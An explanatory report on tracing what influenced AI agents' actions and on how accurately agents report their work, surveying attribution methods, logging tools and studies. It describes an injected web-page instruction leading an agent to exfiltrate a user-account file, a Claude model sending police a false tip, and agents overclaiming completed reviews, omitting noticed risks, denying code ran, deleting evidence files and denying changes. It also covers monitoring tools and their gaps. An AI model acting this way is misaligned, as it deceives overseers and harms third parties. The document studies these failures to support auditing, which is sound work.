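Permission settings show what information the agent could access. The tool results in a complete log show what entered the agent's context, and its stored messages show what it cited.

A command that opens a file does not show that the file's text reached the model. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count a file as touched only if a tool's output contains at least one line that appears in no other file. They count a fault they planted in a file as read only if the output contains every line needed to identify it, so an agent that printed only the first line of a file has not read a fault on line 20.

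A later relation in the table can hold for a source even when the earlier ones don't. For example, an agent can cite a file it never opened. A file can also influence an agent without entering its context if a subagent reads the file and passes on a summary.

Influence is harder to establish because a text can reach the model and have no effect. As with the agent's reasons, two runs can leave the same log even though different sources influenced them. The main exception is a detail that nobody could guess. If the agent types a ten-digit account number that appears only in the chat, the number almost certainly came from there, though the log still doesn't show why the agent decided to use it.

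### How a database query differs

One can calculate which data produced the result of a database query. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance is the source data that had some influence on the result's existence, and where-provenance is the location from which the query extracted the result.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, give the example of a travel website with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. The result includes an agency called BayTours, which has one row in the agencies table and two boat tours in the tours table, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. A *witness* is a set of rows that is enough to put BayTours in the result. There are two that matter here:

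- the agency's row and the Santa Cruz tour
- the agency's row and the Monterey tour

Software can work these out from the query and the tables, because the query contains the rule for matching the names and keeping the boat tours. The answer contains more than a list of the three rows, because a list would not show that the query would return the same result with only one of the two tours. The phone number's where-provenance is the agency's row alone.

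Even for databases, the explanation of a result depends partly on how someone wrote the query. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always return the same results can have different why-provenance, although their smallest witnesses are the same.

A language model has no explicit rule, like a database query, that shows which information it used. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate its output for a given context, but the calculation mixes all the text together, and no step shows that one paragraph was needed and another was not. A model's action also depends on what it learned in training, whereas a query's result depends only on the database. To find out which sources mattered, a tester has to change the context and see whether the model acts differently.

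### Removing a source

The simplest test removes one source from the context and reruns the decision. If C is the full context and a is the action, the effect of a source s is

effect of s = P(a | C) − P(a | C without s).

If the agent changes the join with probability 0.9 when the chat is in its context and 0.3 when it isn't, the chat's effect is 0.6.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced this problem for language models as *context attribution*. It distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. Suppose an agent misreads the wiki page and changes the wrong setting. Someone looking for a source that supports the change will find none, but a removal test can identify the misread page.

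The tester has to decide what counts as the same action. An agent can write the same repair in many ways, so the probability of the exact text may be tiny and may change when only the wording changes. Rerunning the agent several times and counting how often it changes the join in any form is usually more informative.

The tester also has to decide what to do with text the agent wrote after reading the source. Suppose the agent wrote in its reasoning that the supplier had new account numbers, and then changed the join. If the tester deletes the chat but keeps that sentence, the agent can still act on the supplier's remark, and the chat will seem to have had little effect. The tester can avoid this by restarting the run from the point where the chat would have appeared. This takes more computation, but it also measures the chat's effect on the agent's later reasoning.

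### Two sources that say the same thing

Removal tests can fail when the context contains the same information twice. Suppose the employee gets a transcript of the chat from the supplier and finds that a comment in the script makes the same point about the new account numbers. The employee reruns the agent with each combination and gets these invented results:

| Sources in context | Probability of changing the join |
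|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Comment only | 0.9 |
| Chat only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Removing only the comment or only the chat changes nothing, because the other is still there. Testing one source at a time would suggest that neither mattered, yet together they raise the probability by 0.7.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides this 0.7 between them. It adds the sources one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

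| Order | Added by the comment | Added by the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Comment, then chat | 0.7 | 0 |
| Chat, then comment | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses this method to value the documents used to write a summary. It lists the four axioms that together only the Shapley value satisfies. Three of them require that the credits add up to the total, that sources that contribute equally in every combination receive equal credit, and that a source that adds nothing to any combination receive none.

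Two sources can receive equal credit whether the agent needs both or only one, and the difference matters to the employee. Suppose instead that the agent needs both, so that the probability is 0.9 with both and 0.2 with only one or neither. Whichever source comes second then raises the probability by 0.7, and each again receives 0.35. The company could have prevented the change by blocking the chat, which would have made no difference if either source were enough. A list of witnesses distinguishes the two cases because it contains the comment alone and the chat alone if either is enough, but only the pair together if the agent needs both.

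Rerunning the agent cannot show which of two interchangeable sources it used in the original run. Reruns show how the model behaves with each combination of sources, and interchangeable sources produce the same results.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because n sources have 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for twenty sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead remove random sets of sources and fit a simple model that assigns each source a weight. In one example, they needed only 32 trials for a context of 98 sentences. So few trials are enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. Random removal also helps with duplicates, since a trial that removes each sentence with probability one half will remove both copies a quarter of the time.

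Duplicates may be common. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) finds that the same fact often appears in several places in long visual documents, and that tests wrongly reject the other locations when they accept only one.

### Tracing what agents did

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to agents. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need with an agent that gives a customer a refund when the customer only asked about a delayed shipment. The customer may be happy, so nothing looks like an error. In the example, the agent's memory contained earlier refunds that had earned high ratings, and these influenced the agent more than the customer's question did.

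One method adds the steps of an agent's history one at a time and measures how much each step raises the probability of the final action. It then scores each sentence in the most important steps by combining how far the action's probability falls when the sentence is removed with how probable the action is when the model is given only that sentence. In one test, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

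The method adds steps only in the order they occurred, so if two steps contain the same information, the earlier one tends to get all the credit.

The method's top-ranked sentence matched human annotations about 94% of the time. But the test used only eight constructed runs of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, and counted a sentence as correct if five people all judged it most likely to have contributed. The result shows that the method usually picks sentences that look influential to people, who can be wrong about what influenced the model.

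Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) that one action can have different sources, depending on what is asked about it. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, the decision to cancel may rest on a policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. Their benchmark contains 1,396 questions about the policy behind an action, the origin of a detail in it, the spread of an error or the origin of unsafe behaviour.

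The system uses three small open-weight models to read the transcript and never queries the agent's own model. The three models rank the transcript's steps by how strongly each one affects their own preference for the recorded action over an alternative, and by how relevant it is to the question. If they disagree about the top step, another language model chooses among their leading candidates. The system identified the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model tested.

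The correct answer to each question in this benchmark is the step where, according to human-checked labels, the relevant information first took effect in the visible history. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from what caused the action inside the model, so even a perfect score would show only that a system can find where the basis for an action appeared. Each question has only one labelled source, so the scoring may penalise a system for finding a duplicate.

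### Citations added after the answer

A simpler approach is to have the agent cite its sources as it writes. A reader can then check whether a cited passage supports the claim, but this doesn't show that the agent used the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They use the term *post-rationalization* for cases where a model writes an answer from memory, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then cites a page that supports it.

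In one experiment, researchers had the model Command R+ answer questions from retrieved passages. They then copied a few words from its answer into another passage and ran the model again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was one the model had identified as relevant but had not cited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on smaller models and added a control without the copied words. The control matters because a model may cite the passage even without those words. When they altered passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence, the model cited them somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the copied words, the rate was 100%, so the high rate is not evidence that the copied words caused the citations.

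Khan and Bhuyan's main test avoids this problem by using passages the model had received but not cited. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still available. The citation switched in this way for 9% to 15% of cited statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

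Three search agents that developers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers cited no more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment could probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a smaller improvement. The agents also had to use five fixed passages and could not search for themselves.

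A model may also have a legitimate reason to switch its citation, since the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words and the model was told to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied. Even so, a citation that changes when someone copies four words into a passage is poor evidence of where the answer came from, though it can still help a reader check whether the answer is true.

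### Knowledge in the model's weights

An agent may also rely on something it learned in training, which a record of file access cannot show. The agent in the sales example might suspect the join because its training data contained many reports with faulty joins. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect context attribution to reveal such cases by attributing the agent's statement to no part of the context.

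That result is ambiguous if the tester removes only one source at a time, because duplicate sources also produce it. The tester should also remove all the relevant sources together. If the probability of changing the join stays at 0.9, the agent probably relied on the model's general knowledge or the wording of the task. In the example with the comment and the chat, the probability fell to 0.2, so general knowledge was not enough on most runs.

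Sometimes a fact in a file is also in the model's weights, where a tester can't easily remove it. Removing the file will then have no effect, even if the agent got the fact from the file.

The tester can instead change the fact in the file. Suppose a tax guide gives a rate of 20%, which the model also learned in training. The tester can change the guide to 23% and see which rate the agent uses. If the agent uses 23%, it follows the guide when the guide and its memory conflict. It may still have relied on memory in the original run, when the two agreed.

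The source of a private or recent fact is easier to trace. A model can't have learned the supplier's new account numbers if its training ended before the supplier issued them.

### Using a rerun to test the agent's account

An agent's statement about what it relied on is usually better treated as a hypothesis than as the only possible evidence. Suppose the agent says that it changed the join because of the comment in the script. The employee can remove the comment and see whether the agent becomes less likely to make the change, or remove the other sources and see whether the comment alone is enough to prompt it.

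With the invented results above, the comment would have no effect in the first test but would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 in the second. The agent's statement would then be plausible, though the chat could have had the same effect. If the comment had no effect in either test, the employee would have good reason to doubt the statement.

The account is useful here because it reduces the number of tests. With ten sources, testing every source would take 330 reruns, 30 without each source and 30 with all of them in place. Testing only the source that the agent named takes 60, but it can't reveal another source that the agent left out. Agents may well omit sources, since Gema and colleagues found that models' reasoning was least transparent about the influence of material from tools.

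The amount of computation a test needs depends on access to the model and on the size of the effect. With an open-weight model, a tester can read the probability of a recorded action directly. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with small models, removing each step in turn took about 41 passes through the model per question, and ContextCite took 64. Both needed roughly 10 to 16 seconds, while one of the small models in their own method needed two to three.

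With a closed model, the tester may have to rerun the agent with and without a source and count how often it makes a given choice. Ten reruns of each kind would usually reveal a drop in that rate from 0.9 to 0.2, but reliably detecting a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 would take about 200 of each.

Before removing anything, the tester should rerun the agent with its full original context and the recorded tool results. *From Features to Actions* recommends such replays to check explanations of agents' behaviour. If the agent rarely repeats the action even then, the rerun is a poor guide to the original decision.

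Some decisions can't be rerun. The provider may have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face incident. The harness may have replaced part of the context with a summary and kept no copy of the original. A tester can't restart a conversation with an outside person and expect the same replies. In these cases, the agent's account may be the best remaining evidence of what influenced it, but the lack of better evidence doesn't make the account more reliable.

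In the original sales example, the harness kept only the address and length of the supplier's chat, so the employee can't rebuild the context in which the agent changed the join. Unless the supplier provides a transcript, the employee has to rely on the agent even for what the chat said.

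## What the agent did where no record was kept

People often say an action left no record when they mean only that they don't have the record, as with the supplier's chat. How much they need the agent's account depends on why the record is missing.

### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody made a record | The agent phones the supplier, and no software saves the sound or the words |
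| Another party holds the record | The agent uses the supplier's web chat, and only the supplier keeps the transcript |
| A record exists, but nothing ties it to the agent | Two agents share a login, and the file server lists an edit under that login |
| A record exists, but nobody has read it | The harness stores thousands of sessions, and one of them contains a mistaken payment |

After the phone call, the employee can ask the agent or the person who answered, but has to rely on what they say. The chat is easier because the employee can ask the supplier for the transcript. With the shared login, the agent's account can state which agent made the edit, though both agents may claim the edit, or neither may. The mistaken payment needs no account from the agent if someone reads the right session.

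When one agent passes work to another, the second agent's harness may keep no log, another company may run that agent, or both agents may run inside one program, so that the computer's records don't separate them. The log may also be complete but unread. Asking the first agent helps little in any of these cases, since it usually received only a summary of the work.

### Linking model traffic to system events

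Software can close some of these gaps by recording more and by connecting the records it already has. A harness log stops at the tool call, and operating-system events don't show which request led to them. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, which collects both kinds of evidence from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small, checked programs inside the core of an operating system. One of these programs reads the traffic between the agent and its model at the point where the encryption library holds it as plain text. Another records when a running program, or process, starts, opens a file or makes a network connection. A filter keeps only the events from the agent and the processes descended from it.

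AgentSight links a model's response to later events by three signals:

1. **Descent.** The agent, or a process it started, started the process in question.
2. **Timing.** The event came shortly after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. **Content.** The same file name, web address or command appears in the response and in the event.

If a response contains a request for a script called repair.py and a descendant of the agent starts it 200 milliseconds later, all three signals agree. A second language model then checks the linked events for anything suspicious.

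In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, starting with the agent's visit to the page and ending with the file transfer, and the second model identified the attack. Zheng and colleagues also timed three tasks in Claude Code, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. The tasks took between 0.4% and 4.9% longer with AgentSight, or 2.9% on average.

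The AgentSight paper claims that the three signals definitively establish what caused what, but its evidence is three case studies, and it doesn't report how many links were wrong or missing. When subagents work in parallel, their responses can arrive within the same half second, so timing can't show which response an event belongs to. The filter can also remove relevant events. If an agent schedules a script to run at midnight, the system's scheduler starts it, so AgentSight would probably discard the script's events. The tool can read encrypted network traffic, but not reasoning text that the provider has encrypted separately.

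### Linking declared commands to processes

In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) are more cautious about linking the commands an agent declares to the programs that run. An agent may declare a command without the program ever running, and a running program doesn't show which agent asked for it. A wrong link could blame one agent for what another did, which they think may be worse than admitting that the link is unknown.

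When an agent declares a command, their tool searches the processes that started within at most three seconds for any whose program name or arguments fit. Let K(s) be the set of observed processes that fit a declared command s. Then

link(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and no link otherwise.

If two processes fit a command, ExecWeave leaves the command unlinked rather than choosing the nearer process. It labels each link it makes as an inference, not proof of causation.

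The rule can still produce a wrong link if the tool misses the right process. Suppose agents A and B each start a Python script at almost the same time, and the tool observes only B's. B's script is then the only candidate, so the tool links A's command to it. Wong and Chen constructed such cases and confirmed that the error can occur. On their constructed cases, a simpler rule comparing only the program file's location did as well as the full rule.

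The tool's portable version takes snapshots at intervals, so it can easily miss a process. If a process lasts L milliseconds and the tool takes a snapshot every T milliseconds, the chance of catching it is about L/T, capped at 1. Wong and Chen started short-lived processes 30 times at each of several settings. The third column below gives the formula's result for the median lifetimes they measured.

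| Lifetime of the process | Time between snapshots | Expected share caught | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 of 30 |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 72% | 17 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 of 30 |

The largest shortfall is in the first row, probably because delays on the machine made the real time between snapshots longer than 20 milliseconds. A tool that takes snapshots twice a second would nearly always miss a process that reads a file and exits within 16 milliseconds. Wong and Chen therefore warn that a missing event doesn't prove nothing happened. On Linux, ExecWeave can instead follow the individual requests a process makes to the operating system. This avoids the gaps between snapshots but misses anything outside the processes it follows.

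The snapshots also made three test workloads take 62%, 85% and 409% longer, although the 409% increase was only from about 0.09 seconds to 0.47. These workloads performed file operations and started other programs, whereas the agents in the AgentSight tests spent some of their time waiting for a model, so the two sets of figures don't show which tool adds less overhead.

Wong and Chen tried ExecWeave on one run of a real agent framework, AutoGen, with a small model running on the same machine. The tool recorded all four model requests and their responses, and linked the framework's agents to operating-system events. All three links from an agent to a process led to the same process. If that process had edited a file, the operating-system events alone would not have shown which agent was responsible.

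### When the gap belongs to the installation

The same action may leave no record on one computer and a detailed record on another, depending on which recording tools are installed. "Leaves no record" therefore often describes the installation rather than the action. Two people can talk in a corridor without leaving a trace, but when an agent speaks on the phone, every word reaches the model as data, which the company could have saved just as it could have saved a chat.

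Some companies have good reasons not to keep full records. Wong and Chen point out that these can contain passwords, source code and the contents of private files. By default, ExecWeave doesn't store message content when it monitors an agent framework, so someone who installed it to fill a gap like the missing chat might still learn only that a conversation took place.

The company's own records also can't show what happens on someone else's machines. If the agent asks a supplier's system to check an order, the company's records can show the request and the network connection, but only the supplier's records can show what its system then did.

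The simplest remedy for a shared login is to give each agent its own. Wong and Chen suggest passing an identifier along with each request, so that nobody has to match commands and processes by name and time. This works only if the agent, the tools and the services between them all support it. None of these measures can recover a phone call that nobody recorded last month, and recording more worsens the problem of records that nobody reads.

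### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Both the police and Anthropic had a record of it, but more than two months passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

In an automated test, the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They didn't prohibit submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m. the model sent a message saying that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of a suspect,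 according to PhillyVoice, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it in its own test records on 28 September, 72 days later, and notified the police on 7 October, according to the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. PhillyVoice dates the notice to 8 October. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* that the police didn't know about the incident until Anthropic told them, and then found the message in the website's tip records.

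Anthropic's difficulty was that a record of the tip existed but had not been read. The police had a timestamped copy, but reading it sooner would probably not have led them to Anthropic, because the message appeared to come from an anonymous witness. More detailed logging would not have revealed the tip unless a person or program examined the logs.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* describes another of the company's reviews. A person reading one transcript a minute without a break would need more than 900 years to read them all, so software has to do most of the searching, and it may miss events it wasn't designed to look for.

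Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted as one of four categories of unintended behaviour. According to PhillyVoice, the company infers from the test records that the model wrote the tip as sample content for a practice task and did not mean to mislead the police. The text of the tip does not support this inference, because it is a false statement written in the voice of a witness. The best evidence for it is the assignment, which had the model make up tasks and perform them. A model following those instructions could have produced the same message without wanting to deceive anyone.

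The inference is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in the milder explanation and acknowledges that it gave less detail about these cases than it otherwise would have. Asking the model now would add little, since a new copy would have only the same test records to work from.

### Admissions and denials

Anthropic's notice to the police was an admission, which the police could check by looking in one place. On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House said in a statement that the company had told officials "there is no ongoing similar activity" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). To check that denial, an investigator would have to examine everything Anthropic's models are doing on other people's websites. Anthropic's report makes a narrower claim about the harm done, covering only the cases the company has "identified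 to date".

Both statements came from a company, but the same asymmetry applies to what an agent says. A single matching record can confirm an agent's admission that it took a certain kind of action at least once. One contrary record can refute a denial, but confirming the denial requires a complete record of every place where the agent could have acted. If there are n such places, checking an admission that names one of them takes one search, while confirming a general denial takes n.

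The difference is smaller when a denial is specific, because the employee can check a claim like "I sent no email from the company's account on Monday" against the mail server's log. An admission can also be too vague to help. If an agent says only that it may have contacted somebody outside the company, the employee doesn't know whom to call.

Even a specific admission can be hard to test if the other party's records are incomplete. The agent in the sales example might say that the supplier gave it two new account numbers in the chat. If the supplier finds the messages, the employee has good evidence that the conversation took place. But if it finds nothing, the agent may have invented the conversation, or the supplier may delete its chats after a week.

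If an agent simply denies having done something, an investigator has no particular place to look, but the denial is still some evidence if agents that have done such a thing usually admit it.

An agent's account can shorten a search without showing that the search is complete. Suppose an agent visits 400 web pages, and the harness records only the address and length of each visit. The agent reports that it submitted forms on three of them. An employee contacts the owners of those three sites, who all find the forms. This takes an hour instead of weeks, and it confirms everything the agent reported. But if the agent had submitted a fourth form and left it out of its report, the log, the report and the three replies would all be the same.

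The omission may not be deliberate. The agent may have lost that step from its context, or a subagent may have submitted the form.

The employee could check 50 of the other 397 pages, chosen at random. This would find at least one of ten unreported forms about 74% of the time, but a single unreported form only about 13% of the time. Finding no forms from the agent on those 50 pages would therefore be some evidence against widespread omissions, but little evidence against a single one.

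## How accurate agents' reports are where they can be checked

If an agent submits a form but doesn't mention it in its report, and nothing else recorded the submission, nobody can tell how unusual the omission is. Where software has logged the agent's work, researchers can compare the final report with the log and count the discrepancies. In studies of coding agents from late 2026, the share of runs with a false, unsupported or misleading report ranges from about one in twenty to more than half. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and how hard the tasks were.

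### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the plan an agent stated, the log of its tool calls and its final report. Their sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents. A language model extracted the separate steps from each plan and the separate claims from each report. Software then looked for the log entry that each claim referred to, using file names and commands where it could, and a language model handled the rest. They defined omission as

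omission = 1 − (log entries that some claim refers to) / (all log entries).

Across 5,115 sessions the average was 0.906, so a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions, or about one in eleven.

Much of this omission is just brevity. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a sentence saying that the agent corrected the same import in 30 files would count as mentioning one edit. A session with the median 59 actions and four claims could therefore score no higher than 4/59, or about 7%, however informative its report was. The average is above 7% because a few claims cover a larger share of a short session. Many of the unmentioned actions were presumably routine, such as opening a file to see what was in it.

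Omission hardly depended on how well the work had gone. It was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A user therefore can't judge how well the work went by how full the report is.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps in their stated plans. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of six action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and counted a planned step as abandoned if the agent never took an action of that type. An agent that planned to run the tests but only ran a search command would not count as abandoning the step, so the true share may be higher.

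They then asked whether a report resembles the plan or the work. For a report R and another sequence X, they calculated

C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|,

where LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that appears in both in the same order, and |R| is the length of the report's sequence. Their repair index is C(R, plan) − C(R, log), which is positive if the report fits the plan better than the log.

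Suppose an agent plans to read a script, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and edits one but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the script and ran the tests. The report's sequence is "write, run". The plan contains both steps in that order (1) and the log contains only the first (0.5), so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Across 2,327 sessions the median index was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose as the work departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). In the sessions where agents departed furthest, the report usually resembled the plan more than the work.

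Part of this rise follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and the index can't be positive. But the index doesn't have to become positive when the agent abandons its plan, so the positive values in those cases are evidence of real drift. The measure is coarse because it treats running the tests and running any other command as the same step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also caution that it concerns the sequence of work a report implies, and doesn't show that the agent meant to mislead or misstated the outcome.

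### Claims the record does not support

The language model that matched claims to actions also judged whether the log supported each claim, and it found 35.3% unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from this figure because the model failed their check. They judged 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts and found 36% supported, whereas the model had found 67% supported. Their verdicts matched the model's on 56% of the claims, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

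In most of the disagreements, the model had rated the agent's claim too favorably. In one session the agent reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no push command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore regard 35.3% as a lower bound. Their own verdicts on 99 claims don't give a better estimate, since they sampled from every verdict category but not in proportion to its frequency.

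Human annotation of the same collection gives a firmer figure. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 randomly sampled reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%) and more than one in 100. One researcher annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. They counted a claim if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, so some of the counted claims may have been true.

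In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated what the agent's work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. The merge, the tests and the push had all happened, and a user who checked the log would have found them there.

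These 339 claims include only problems that a user noticed, and users may miss the worst ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated failures of delegated work, including agents misrepresenting their actions. They rated the failures they considered more severe as harder to notice.

A narrower count can produce a much lower rate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) checks only whether agents that marked their work as verified had run a relevant test after their last change to the code. It reports that the mark was unsupported in 22 of 510 runs (about 4%) under one arrangement and 32 of 510 (about 6%) under another. These figures are less reliable than human annotations because a single AI assistant reviewed the records and could see the overall results while doing so. But a lower rate is also expected when only one claim per run is checked,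 since an ordinary report makes several.

Agents have been more accurate when admitting they fell short than when claiming success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents on building and improving other agents, compared final reports with the record of the work. The record did not support nine of the reports, all of which claimed completion. In another 21 reports, the agent admitted that it had failed or only partly finished, and the record contradicted none of them. The numbers are small, but the result suggests that a user with limited time should check claims of success first.

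### Reviews that agents claimed to have finished

OverclaimBench, a set of tests by Smyth and colleagues, measures one kind of overstatement under controlled conditions. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a short brief. The agent might audit the security of a billing service or vet 240 mathematical proofs. The files always fit within the model's context, all the tools work, and the prompt includes a request to report how the agent scoped its review. An agent that skips some files can therefore still give an accurate report by saying that it did.

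The researchers ran each of twelve models 20 times on each task. Eight were proprietary and ran in their makers' harnesses, and four were open-weight and ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs. A file counted as opened even if only one distinctive line of it appeared in a tool's output. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each report alongside a list of the files the agent had and hadn't seen, and sorted the incomplete runs into three groups.

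| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saw every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Agent skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Agent skipped files and claimed to have read them all | 409 | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together they made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, and the share ranged across models from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

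Counting omissions and false claims separately, as the table does, is useful because a user needs different checks to find them. A user can find a false claim by comparing the report's sentences with the log. An omission leaves no sentence to compare, so someone has to decide what the agent should have mentioned. An agent can also have a good reason to read selectively, and then its only fault is not disclosing that it did so.

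The combined rate can hide large differences between models. Grok 4.6 was misleading in 76% of its incomplete runs, more than Claude Opus 5, but it made an explicit false claim in only 10% of them. Opus 5 made such claims in 59% of its incomplete runs and never just stayed silent about a gap. Grok's reports would therefore seem much more accurate to a user who checked only for false statements, but Opus 5 would better serve a user who wanted to know whether the review was complete, because it admitted its gaps more often.

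A user who trusts a false claim of a complete review could be left with many undetected defects. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed everything missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate of agents that saw every file. They probably missed more because they read less, not because of the claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had entered their context and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted their gaps missed an even larger share, though many of them were reviewing the proofs, where defects were harder to find. Their users knew that the review was partial.

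Seeing every file is also a low standard. Of the runs that met it, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. An agent can also read a defective passage without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, it sometimes restated the faulty step in corrected form and certified that it had checked the argument line by line. The log would show that the model had received the whole proof, but not whether the model had checked it.

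The researchers also tested whether dividing the work would help. They ran six of the models 600 times with subagents forbidden and 600 times with subagents required. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of those reviews that agents reported misleadingly rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

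These rates come from demanding reviews and shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also adjusted the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Reports compared with records outside the agent's control

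A log of tool calls can omit what a command sets off, so the most thorough comparison also needs a record from outside the agent's environment. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave 15 models a routine data-processing task in a folder that contained untrusted code. All the code did when it ran was leave a marker file. A monitor that the agents couldn't alter recorded every change to the files.

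The code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. In 46 of those 62, the agent expressed some awareness of the security risk while it worked, but only 13 of the final reports mentioned any security issue. So in at least 33 of the 49 trials where the report mentioned none, the agent had noticed a risk and left it out.

In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. Some of these denials may have been sincere, because an agent that has decided not to run a file can run it indirectly without noticing. In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the marker file, so an investigator who looked only at the folder's final state could also have been misled.

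False denials also happen outside tests. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a coding agent working inside the company had denied making a change when its user asked directly, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

### Training a model to confess

Agents may overclaim because training rewards work that looks finished. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if a grader can't tell finished work from a convincing claim that it is finished, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it. OpenAI had earlier tried to correct its o3 model's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

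OpenAI has also tried to remove the incentive by asking for a second account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

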